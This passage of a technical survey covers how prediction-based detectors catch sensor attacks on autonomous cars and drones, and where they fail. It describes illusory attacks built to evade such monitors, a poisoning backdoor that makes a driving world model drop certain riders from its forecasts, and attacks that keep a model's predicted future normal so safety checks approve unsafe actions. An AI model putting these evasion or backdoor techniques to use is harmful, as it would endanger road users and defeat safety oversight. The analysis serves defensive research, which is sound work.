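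*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) instead compares each new score with a weighted quantile of other scores, to allow for data that changes over time. But if a car kept updating its calibration scores as it drove, the detector could come to treat a slow attack as normal.

Very low false alarm rates need a lot of calibration data, because p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration scores, the lowest possible p is 0.001. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses that level for a monitor and calculates that, with data every 10 seconds, it gives about one false alarm every three hours. At 10 checks per second, the same level would give one every 100 seconds.

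### Adding up errors over time

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) combines many small errors:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − b).

The allowance b is normally a little higher than the average clean score, so the sum S_t tends to return to zero when nothing unusual is happening. The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a separate threshold. In this example, b is 1.5, the threshold is 2, and an attack starts at frame 6.

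| Frame | Score s_t | Cumulative sum S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 6, attack begins | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.6, alarm |

No attacked frame scores much higher than the harmless peak in frame 3, so the two would be hard to separate with a threshold on single frames. The sum detects the attack at the fourth attacked frame because the errors persist.

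If the error fades, the cumulative sum can do worse than a single-frame threshold. Suppose the attacked frames score 3.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1. The sum goes to 1.5, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.9, and never reaches its threshold of 2. A single-frame threshold of 2.5 would catch this attack on the first frame. The sum also grows while a real car keeps braking, since each new forecast is wrong in the same direction. A detector could run both rules, but it would then have the false alarms from each.

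### From rates per frame to alarms per hour

The rates in this part are illustrative, not measurements of any real detector or of how common attacks are.

A detector that checks 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With a false alarm rate of 5% per frame, it raises 1,800 false alarms an hour. At its most sensitive setting, the best detector on the MAAD highway data flagged half of all normal time steps, which would produce 18,000 false alarms an hour at the same checking rate. PercepGuard's 5% rate is per object, so a car that met 200 objects an hour would have 10 false alarms in that time.

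Requiring three alarms in a row can reduce this number. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three would be 0.05³ = 0.000125, which would leave 4.5 alarms an hour.

False alarms in successive frames are not independent. Suppose that after one falsely flagged frame, the next has an 80% chance of being falsely flagged too. The 1,800 falsely flagged frames an hour then form about 360 runs, averaging five frames each. About 64% of those runs last at least three frames, so the car still gets about 230 false alarms an hour, roughly 50 times as many as it would if the frames were independent.

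*LSRE* (2025) tested this kind of filter, which smooths the alarm over time, on a detector of risky driving situations. In 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator, the filter cut the false alarm rate from 8.29% to 0.98% per frame. At 10 checks a second, the lower rate would still produce about 350 false alarm frames an hour.

A rule that waits for repeated alarms can also miss attacks. In the earlier Kalman filter calculation, a false jump of 3 metres produced errors of 3, 1.15 and 0.44 metres in successive frames. Only the first two exceed the 0.91-metre limit, so a rule that requires alarms in three frames misses the attack. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) required obstacles to persist before the car braked for them, which prevented 63.7% of false emergency braking. However, an attacker can get past this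 rule by making false objects persist.

At 36,000 frames per hour, one false alarm per 1,000 hours corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ per frame. A conformal detector that judged single frames would need at least 36 million calibration scores, or 1,000 hours of driving, to produce a p-value that small.

Because attacks are rare, precision stays low even at much lower false alarm rates. Suppose attacks happen once per 10,000 hours of driving, and a detector catches 99% of them and raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 10,000 hours, it raises on average 0.99 real alarms and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would barely increase that share. For half of its alarms to be real, the detector could raise only about one false alarm per 10,000 hours.

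### A conformal detector for emergency braking

In *Real-time detection of deception attacks in cyber-physical systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2023) tested a detector on tampered camera images in simulated driving, so the evidence for image prediction against camera attacks extends beyond Atari games. In the CARLA simulation, a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from the camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to brake. The attacker replaces the camera images so that the car brakes too gently and hits the obstacle.

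The detector combines several of the methods above:

1. A world model compresses each image, predicts up to 20 steps ahead, and turns the predictions back into images.
2. The detector compares the current image with the predictions for it from 1, 2, 3 and up to N steps earlier. Each comparison gives a squared prediction error.
3. It converts each error into a p-value, using separate calibration scores for each number of steps, because older predictions are less accurate.
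4. It combines the p-values p_1 to p_N into one number, M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε · p_k^(ε−1) dε, which grows when many of them are small. With two p-values, M is about 0.5 if both are 0.5 and about 25 if both are 0.01.
5. A cumulative sum adds up these numbers over time.

All N p-values concern the same image, so they are far from independent, and the conformal guarantee does not apply to the final alarm. The false alarm rate has to be measured by testing.

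The researchers used 80 clean episodes for training, 20 for calibration and 100 for testing, plus 100 attacked episodes for each type of attack. The table gives one of the better settings for each attack.

| What the attacker does to the video | Clean episodes with a false alarm | Attacks missed | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replays earlier frames | 12 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.01 s |
| Plays past frames backwards | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.8 s |
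| Freezes the image | 12 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.7 s |
| Halves the speed | 8 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 1.2 s |

The older monitor, which judges single images, missed at least 71 of the 100 simple replays because every replayed frame is a normal image. Prediction clearly helps against these replays. The half-speed video mostly went undetected, probably because a car approaching an obstacle more slowly also looks normal.

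The 100 clean episodes produced twelve false alarms, a rate of about 43 an hour. Each episode has 199 frames at intervals of 50 milliseconds, so all 100 together last only about 17 minutes. They also all show the same obstacle on the same stretch of road, which should make prediction unusually easy. But they contain only braking approaches, so the hourly rate does not apply directly to ordinary driving.

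According to the abstract, false alarm and miss rates were below 10% in most experiments. For the first three attacks, however, every listed setting of the new detector had a false alarm rate of 12% to 16% per episode. The settings also do not fit the published formula, because with the printed allowance of −1, the sum would rise by at least 1 per frame and pass its threshold of 35 within two seconds in every episode. Perhaps the researchers summed the logarithm of M instead, which can be negative.

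The same paper gives a more useful figure, the number of false alarms over time, for a water treatment plant. Using five sensor and control values, the detector caught all ten attacks and raised nine false alarms in four days, or about one every 11 hours. Cai and Koutsoukos call this acceptable for the plant but conclude that their error rates in general are not low enough to guarantee safety.

### SAVIOR and the vehicle's own motion

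*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) keeps a separate cumulative sum of absolute prediction errors for each sensor on a drone and a small car. The researchers start with known equations of motion instead of training a neural network, and fit quantities such as thrust and drag to recorded data. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, then predicts the next sensor values from the control commands.

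In one test, the small car was following a line on the floor when an attacker shifted the line's apparent position by half a metre. SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.1 seconds. It detected false GPS positions on the drone after 0.2 seconds.

On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks on the gyroscope at a false alarm rate below 2%, while an older detector needed a rate of about 40% to do the same. The older detector used linear equations and averaged squared errors over a three-second window, then reset. Because the two detectors differ in both their equations and their alarm rules, the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from SAVIOR's cumulative sum. The paper also does not make clear whether the 2% is a share of time steps or of flights. If it is a share of time steps, a detector that checks 10 times a second would raise up to 720 false alarms an hour.

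In simulation, a gust of wind moved the drone in a way that its equations did not predict, and SAVIOR raised a false alarm. Adding a wind sensor and including the wind in the equations solved the problem. A sudden event in traffic has an effect similar to the gust's, but a car has no comparable sensor for another driver's decision to brake.

### Sequential tests in simulated control tasks

The other studies of cumulative sums use simulated robots and simple games, and they test faults instead of attacks. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) predicted the next observation with several types of model and added up the errors. Averaged over groups of faults, detection took about 3 to 10 time steps, but 7% to 20% of normal time steps raised a false alarm. They say practical use would require improvements of orders of magnitude. They also found that predicting 10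 or 20 steps ahead helped detect slowly growing sensor drift, while most other sensor faults were easier to detect by predicting one step ahead.

Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, set their threshold more carefully. They calculate the cumulative sum in clean episodes, record its highest value in each, and choose a threshold that only 1% of those values exceed. This targets a false alarm rate of 1% per episode and requires no examples of faults.

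They apply this rule to PEDM, the prediction-error detector by Haider and colleagues, and to their own DEXTER. DEXTER calculates hundreds of statistics from the last 10 observations and measures how unusual they are, without forecasting anything. The table gives average detection times in steps, with a missed fault counted as a full episode of about 200 steps.

| Task and change | PEDM with cumulative sum | DEXTER with cumulative sum |
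|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, severe change in actions or physics | 1 to 3 | 50 to 200 |
| Balancing a pole, noise becomes correlated over time | 79 to 199 | 13 to 23 |
| Moving a robot arm, severe change in actions or physics | 53 to 201 | 52 to 130 |

In the second row, the noise is as strong after the change as before, but each value now depends on earlier ones. The prediction error stays about the same size, so it barely reveals the change. The researchers compare this noise to a smudge on a camera lens, which distorts many images in a similar way.

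The robot arm results show that a high AUROC does not guarantee timely alarms. When a strong force pushed on the arm, PEDM's AUROC was 98%, but its average detection time was 200.8 steps, so it hardly ever raised an alarm in time. Attacked steps usually scored higher than clean ones, but the sum rarely passed a threshold high enough to limit false alarms in clean episodes.

Nasvytis and colleagues do not report how many false alarms they had in testing. Their published pseudocode lets the running sum fall below zero while setting the threshold but not while looking for faults, which could push the actual false-alarm rate above 1%. They also subtract only the average clean score, with no extra margin, so the sum tends to move further from zero the longer an episode lasts. A threshold set on 200-step episodes would therefore probably cause many false alarms on an hour-long drive.

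DEEDEE (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) simplifies DEXTER to two statistics: the average of the last 10 observations and the similarity of the latest one to the others. It trains in about two seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 for DEXTER. On correlated observation noise in the pole task, DEEDEE had an AUROC of 84% to 96%, compared with 51% to 62% for PEDM. PEDM was usually much better at detecting severe changes to the robot arm, with 95% to 99% in four of five tests, compared with 65% to 72% for DEEDEE. The paper mentions a version with a cumulative sum but gives no false alarm rates or detection delays for it.

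### What a credible evaluation reports

An evaluation of an attack detector should state how many hours of unattacked driving it includes. If a detector raises no false alarms in T hours, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true false-alarm rate is about 3/T per hour. After 17 minutes without a false alarm, that bound is still about 10 per hour. Showing that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

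An evaluation should report false alarms per hour, counting a run of alarms from one event as a single alarm. The test driving should include rain, junctions, hidden pedestrians and hard braking about as often as they occur in real driving.

Separate results for cars, cyclists and pedestrians are necessary because an average can hide a high false alarm rate for one of them. If a detector checks 980 cars and 20 cyclists, and wrongly flags 8 cars and 2 cyclists, its overall false alarm rate is 1% per object, but its rate for cyclists is 10%.

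Researchers should fix the threshold before the test, using drives that are not in the test data. If neighbouring frames from one drive end up in both the calibration and test data, the results will look better than they should. *Driver Takeovers*, a study outside security, set its thresholds on training data and tested them on separate groups. The target false alarm rate was 2%, and the measured rate was 2.3% per window (29 of 1,268 windows).

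A detection rate is most useful when it is given at a false alarm rate that the operator can accept. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) gives such rates for a vehicle fleet monitor, which caught 23.4% of anomalies at a false alarm rate of 1% and 52.9% at 5%. These anomalies were not attacks, but the results show the trade-off between detecting more anomalies and raising fewer false alarms.

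None of the published attack detectors described so far appears to meet the whole standard. ADoPT and 3D-TC2 report false alarms per frame, and PercepGuard and PhySense report them per object. ADoPT also has no single setting that is fixed for all ghosts. Cai and Koutsoukos list several thresholds for each attack instead of choosing one. Nasvytis and colleagues set their threshold from clean episodes alone, but not for driving. Quinonez and colleagues come closest to an hourly rate for a vehicle, because one of their tests uses the expected time between false alarms.

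Measuring false alarms does not require any attacks, and the detector can run in the background without affecting how the car drives. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10 hours a day covers 3,000 hours in three days, while a university team with one car would need 300 days.

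## Which attacks leave little or no prediction error?

A dynamics-consistent attack leaves little prediction error because its false scene evolves as a real one would. Examples include the camouflage that gradually shifts a car's bounding box into the next lane and the half-speed video that Cai and Koutsoukos mostly failed to detect. A better predictor would catch some of these attacks, but no predictor would catch them all.

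### The limit for any detector

Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, work out where that point lies. They consider an agent, such as a program that controls a robot, and an attacker who replaces what it observes. Let P be the probability distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions without an attack, and Q the distribution with one. The attacker tries to reduce the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping

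KL(P ‖ Q) ≤ ε.

World models use this divergence to score surprise, but here it compares entire sequences. The result is an ε-illusory attack, or a perfect illusory attack if ε is zero.

The constraint caps what a detector can achieve. If a detector has a false alarm rate F and a detection rate D, both per sequence, then

F · ln(F / D) + (1 − F) · ln((1 − F) / (1 − D)) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

The left side is zero only when D equals F. So if attacked and normal sequences have identical distributions, a detector that raises an alarm on 3% of normal sequences also raises one on 3% of attacked sequences. Raising alarms at random would work just as well. This holds for every detector that uses only these observations, however well it predicts.

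A small divergence leaves a little room. For a false alarm rate of 3% per sequence, the inequality gives these ceilings:

| Divergence between normal and attacked sequences | Highest possible detection rate, per sequence |
|---|---|
| 0 nats | 3% |
| 0.01 nats | 6% |
| 0.1 nats | 17% |
| 1 nat | 69% |

### What undetectability costs the attacker

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a one-step task. A system starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The agent observes the state, chooses one of two actions and receives a reward. The published averages fit rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 0.5 for the right action in B, and 0 for a wrong action. An agent that sees the true state therefore earns 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0.5 = 1 on average.

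An attacker who doesn't care about detection shows the wrong state every time, and the agent earns no reward. But A then appears in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so over 30 episodes the agent would see it about 20 times instead of 10.

The perfect illusory attack shows B whenever the true state is A, and shows A in half of the episodes where the true state is B. The agent therefore sees A in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same as without an attack. It chooses correctly only when the true state is B and the attack shows B, which happens in a third of episodes, so it earns 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6. The attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage to avoid detection.

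An attacker who hides pedestrians from a car would have to add false ones elsewhere at the same rate to keep the overall statistics normal. This only matters over many drives, because a single drive gives the car too few observations to detect that pedestrians are rarer than they should be.

### Illusory attacks in simulation

The researchers tested their attacks on four simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a pendulum, and making two robots move forwards (Hopper and HalfCheetah). The agent used PEDM, the prediction-error detector by Haider and colleagues, with a cumulative sum that the researchers tuned to a false alarm rate of 3% per episode. The table compares the ε-illusory attack with an earlier type of attack, which an algorithm learned without a limit on detectability. Both attacks could change the observations by the same amount.

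| Task | Clean episodes flagged | Earlier attack flagged | ε-illusory attack flagged | Reward: clean | Reward: earlier attack | Reward: ε-illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 500 | 9 | 11 |
| Pendulum | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | −189 | −1,387 | −980 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2,595 | −1,644 | −241 |
| Hopper | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 958 | −762 | −261 |

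The ε-illusory attacks did slightly to moderately less damage and were almost never detected. Perfect illusory attacks, which start from a mirrored state and then follow the simulator's own physics, raised alarms in 2.9% to 3.1% of episodes, about the same rate as with no attack. In Hopper, the perfect version reduced the reward only from 958 to 679, so making an attack fully undetectable can limit the damage it does.

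These detection rates partly reflect how the attacks were trained. Because the true divergence is hard to compute, the training instead penalised the squared difference between each false observation and the one that the physics would predict from the previous false observation. This prediction error is nearly the same quantity that PEDM measures, so a detector that measured something else might do better. In HalfCheetah, PEDM flagged fewer attacked episodes than clean ones, perhaps because the false observations were easier to predict than real ones. An alarm for suspiciously small errors, similar to Peri and Wool's check for frozen images, might catch such attacks.

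Ten graduate students also watched short videos of CartPole and the pendulum and marked the ones that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory clip. They marked 81% to 83% of videos with earlier attacks, 32% of those with ε-illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack. With ten people and that many false alarms, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between ε-illusory attacks and no attack.

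### What a physical attacker lacks

These results do not carry over directly to vehicles. In the simulations, the attacker could read the true state, replace the whole observation from the first step, and calculate what should follow each of the agent's actions. The observations were lists of at most 17 numbers. An attacker with a laser or a printed patch controls only part of what a car senses, and usually starts after the car has observed some of the real scene. A patch can't respond when the car brakes or steers. The car also measures its own speed and rotation, and a false scene has to agree with those measurements.

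An imperfect physical attack can still go undetected if it keeps prediction errors below the alarm threshold. That threshold has to be high enough that braking cars, cut-ins and pedestrians don't trigger false alarms.

An attacker can also avoid a sudden onset by setting up the attack before the car arrives. The published test of 3D-TC2 did not cover this case.

### A parked car that seems to pull out

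*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* tests an attack of this kind, in which ordinary objects near a parked car disturb the box that a passing vehicle's LiDAR system draws around the parked car. The forecaster then predicts that the parked car is about to move, possibly into the passing vehicle's path.

On nuScenes, the predicted path crossed the vehicle's planned path in up to 63% of cases. In a test of 100 scenes at four speeds each, more than half of the 400 plans involved sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The attack also changed the plan substantially in 18 of 20 trials with a real test car, at 5 and 10 km/h.

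PercepGuard's 4 alarms in 400 attacked scenes make this look like an attack without a prediction error. But the researchers noticed that although the box usually stayed within a metre of its normal position, its heading jumped around and sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. A real car can only turn so fast. Its largest possible change of heading between two frames is about

Δh = v · Δt · tan(θ) / L,

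where v is its speed, Δt the time between frames, θ its maximum steering angle and L the distance between its axles. With the paper's values of 1 radian and 2.5 metres, a car moving at 1 metre per second can turn by at most 3.6 degrees in 0.1 seconds.

A check that raised an alarm when at least two frames broke this limit flagged 178 of the 400 scenes. Replacing the impossible states with predicted ones reduced the share of predicted collisions from 40% to 25%. The paper gives no false alarm rate with these figures, and LiDAR detectors can also misjudge the heading of a real parked car. Still, in almost half of the scenes the attack left a clear error in heading, which PercepGuard does not use. The check missed the attack in the other 222 scenes.

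The forecast is also wrong, because the parked car never moves. A detector that stored the forecast would find a large error a few seconds later, but the vehicle may already have braked by then.

### Drones that follow a person

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that use a camera to follow someone. Such a drone keeps its distance by holding the person's bounding box at a constant size. A printed umbrella makes the tracker's box shrink, so the drone flies closer. One version of the attack also keeps the box shaped like a person and shrinks it gradually, as if the person were walking away at a plausible speed.

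The table shows how often two defences raised an alarm on recorded video, averaged over four trackers. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate object detector's box and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally.

| Defence | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Basic attack | Consistent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

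Making the attack consistent did little to reduce its success. Against one of the trackers, the original pattern had an average success rate of 78.7%, compared with 76.8% for the version designed to evade PercepGuard and 69.4% for the version designed to evade VOGUES. Against another tracker, both consistent versions worked better than the original.

PercepGuard had little to detect because the label "pedestrian" was correct throughout and only the apparent distance was false. VOGUES flagged half of the consistent attacks, but it flagged ordinary umbrellas even more often, so its alarms would be of little use in rain, when many pedestrians carry umbrellas.

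The third defence, VisionGuard, is the most similar to the detectors in the earlier sections. It forecasts the vehicle's own speed and raises an alarm when the prediction errors grow too large. In a simulated flight, it missed the attack at every threshold tested, including thresholds that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test used only one attacked and one normal sequence of about 13 seconds each, but the result makes sense because a drone that speeds up smoothly towards a shrinking box is easy to predict.

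Xie and colleagues' attack also worked against three commercial drones, but they did not test in those flights whether the consistent version would get past a defence.

### Attacks on the predictor

So far, the predictor has been honest and the attacker has altered the observations. An attacker may also be able to corrupt the predictor, with different results:

| Observation | Prediction | Prediction error |
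|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | Large, so the detector can catch the attack |
| Correct | Corrupted | Large, so the detector raises a false alarm |
| False | Corrupted to match | Small, so the attack goes unnoticed |

Most published attacks on world models make the model's predictions badly wrong. *BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026) makes barely visible changes to one input image that severely degrade the video the model generates. A detector that relied on such a model would find very large errors everywhere. These errors would not hide an attack, but they could make the detector useless or persuade its operator to switch it off.

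Other attacks keep the prediction plausible. In *When World Models Dream Wrong*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) alter the map and object-box inputs of two models that generate driving videos. Vehicles appear, vanish or end up in the wrong lane, while a standard measure of image quality worsens by only about 9%. In the most successful setting, 55% of targeted attacks produced the intended change as rated by human judges, and 30% as rated by GPT-5. The attacker needs full access to the model. The researchers found that training on such videos made a planner about 20% worse, but they did not test an attack detector.

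An attacker who can tamper with the training data doesn't need access while the car is driving. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) poisoned 5% of the clips used to fine-tune a driving world model. In those clips, a delivery rider with a yellow helmet approaches in the first four frames and is missing from the next four. The poisoned model dropped such riders from its forecasts in 92.5% of test cases, compared with 18.8% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips. The planning module had been trained only on correct driving, but in 86.2% of cases the rider was missing from the forecast and the module planned to keep going. These results describe planned paths, not real or simulated crashes.

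Without a trigger, the poisoned model's forecasts were no worse than the clean model's, so ordinary accuracy tests would not expose it. *When the World Lies* (2026) similarly found that, for world models that predict latent states, forecasts from the backdoored and clean models barely diverged over seven steps on clean data.

The rider in the BadDreamer attack is a real person who appears in the camera image but not in the model's prediction. The prediction error would be large, so a detector would raise an alarm. But if the car responds by deleting the unexpected object or acting on the prediction, the defence itself makes the car plan as if the rider were not there. The backdoor could also help hide a second attack. If someone erased the rider from the camera image, the image would show an empty road, matching the prediction. Shuai and colleagues did not test that combination, and they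 leave methods for detecting the backdoor to future work.

### When one model both acts and checks

Using a car's planning model for detection as well saves computation, but one attack may then affect both jobs.

*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tests attacks on world-action models, which predict the future and choose a robot's actions together. Some safety systems check the predicted future before the robot acts, on the assumption that a dangerous action will show up there. The attacks made small digital changes to the camera images of simulated robot arms. An attack aimed only at disrupting the actions cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. A second attack also tried to keep the predicted future close to normal, and partly succeeded while still disrupting many tasks. Failed runs tended to have larger changes in the actions than successful ones, but the changes in the predicted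 future overlapped between the two groups, so the predicted future alone was a poor guide to which runs would fail.

Comparing that predicted future with later camera images might still work, because a wrong action leads to a different scene, but the robot would already have moved. The second kind of corruption may also be detectable directly. *SteerTrace* (2026) mentions a study that altered the predicted future itself and then detected the alteration with a denoiser, a network that removes noise.

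*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey, calls the general problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a wrong but confident model makes a dangerous action look safe. This can happen even when the model itself works properly. If an attacker hides an obstacle from the camera, the model starts from a false scene and correctly predicts that the vehicle will hit nothing in it. The survey found no benchmark that measures world-model predictions under attack. It recommends recording the prediction, the safety decision and the actual outcome for every attacked run, so that researchers can count how often a system approves an unsafe action.

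Attackers can also target uncertainty estimates. The survey mainly covers models that become too confident, but too little confidence also helps an attacker evade a prediction-error detector. In the earlier Kalman filter example, doubling the filter's assumed standard deviation would raise the largest error that goes undetected from 0.91 to 1.82 metres.

### What makes evasion harder

Longer histories help because the divergence of a whole sequence is the sum of what each step contributes. Suppose an attack contributes 0.001 nats per frame at 10 frames per second. With a false alarm rate of 3% per sequence, even the best possible detector could catch at most 9% of such attacks after 3 seconds, 17% after 10 seconds and 69% after 100 seconds. Only an attack whose data is statistically identical to normal driving can stay hidden indefinitely. However, many attacks need only a few seconds, and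 a real detector has to learn what normal driving looks like from limited data.

A predictor with a long memory also forces the attacker to plan ahead. To fool the Atari detector, an attacker who knew about it would have to make the predicted frame lead to the same wrong action as the observed one. The attacker would need to alter several earlier frames without triggering an alarm on any of them. This is harder than fooling the policy once, but may still be possible. In the drone tests, PercepGuard checked ten frames at a time, and the consistent attack still evaded it.

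Adding context seems to have helped more. The heading check caught far more of the LiDAR attacks than PercepGuard did, and knowing both vehicles' speeds probably helped PercepGuard against attackers who could tamper only with the camera. A drone could use its own motion similarly. If it has flown 8 metres towards someone whose box still implies the original distance, the box is correct only if the person has also moved 8 metres away, which the drone could check against the background.

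A second predictor helps only if it differs enough from the first. Attacks that Li, Yang and Wang optimised on one world-action model worked almost as well on related models, within 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points of attacks made for the target. But the drone patterns designed to shrink the box progressively averaged a 53.6% success rate on the tracker they were made for and 4.0% on other trackers. Two versions of one model may therefore provide much less protection than two models with different designs and training data.

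Suppose the agent in the one-step example has a second sensor that always reports the true state and that the attacker cannot reach. The perfect illusory attack still leaves the first sensor's statistics unchanged, but the two sensors disagree whenever the attacker falsifies a reading, which happens in two thirds of episodes. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to control both sensors and keep their readings consistent. Real sensors also make errors, so a single disagreement is weaker evidence of an attack than it is here. A physical object in the road can also affect the camera and the LiDAR at once. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software may not be enough, and that designers also need to make the sensors and their data links harder to tamper with.
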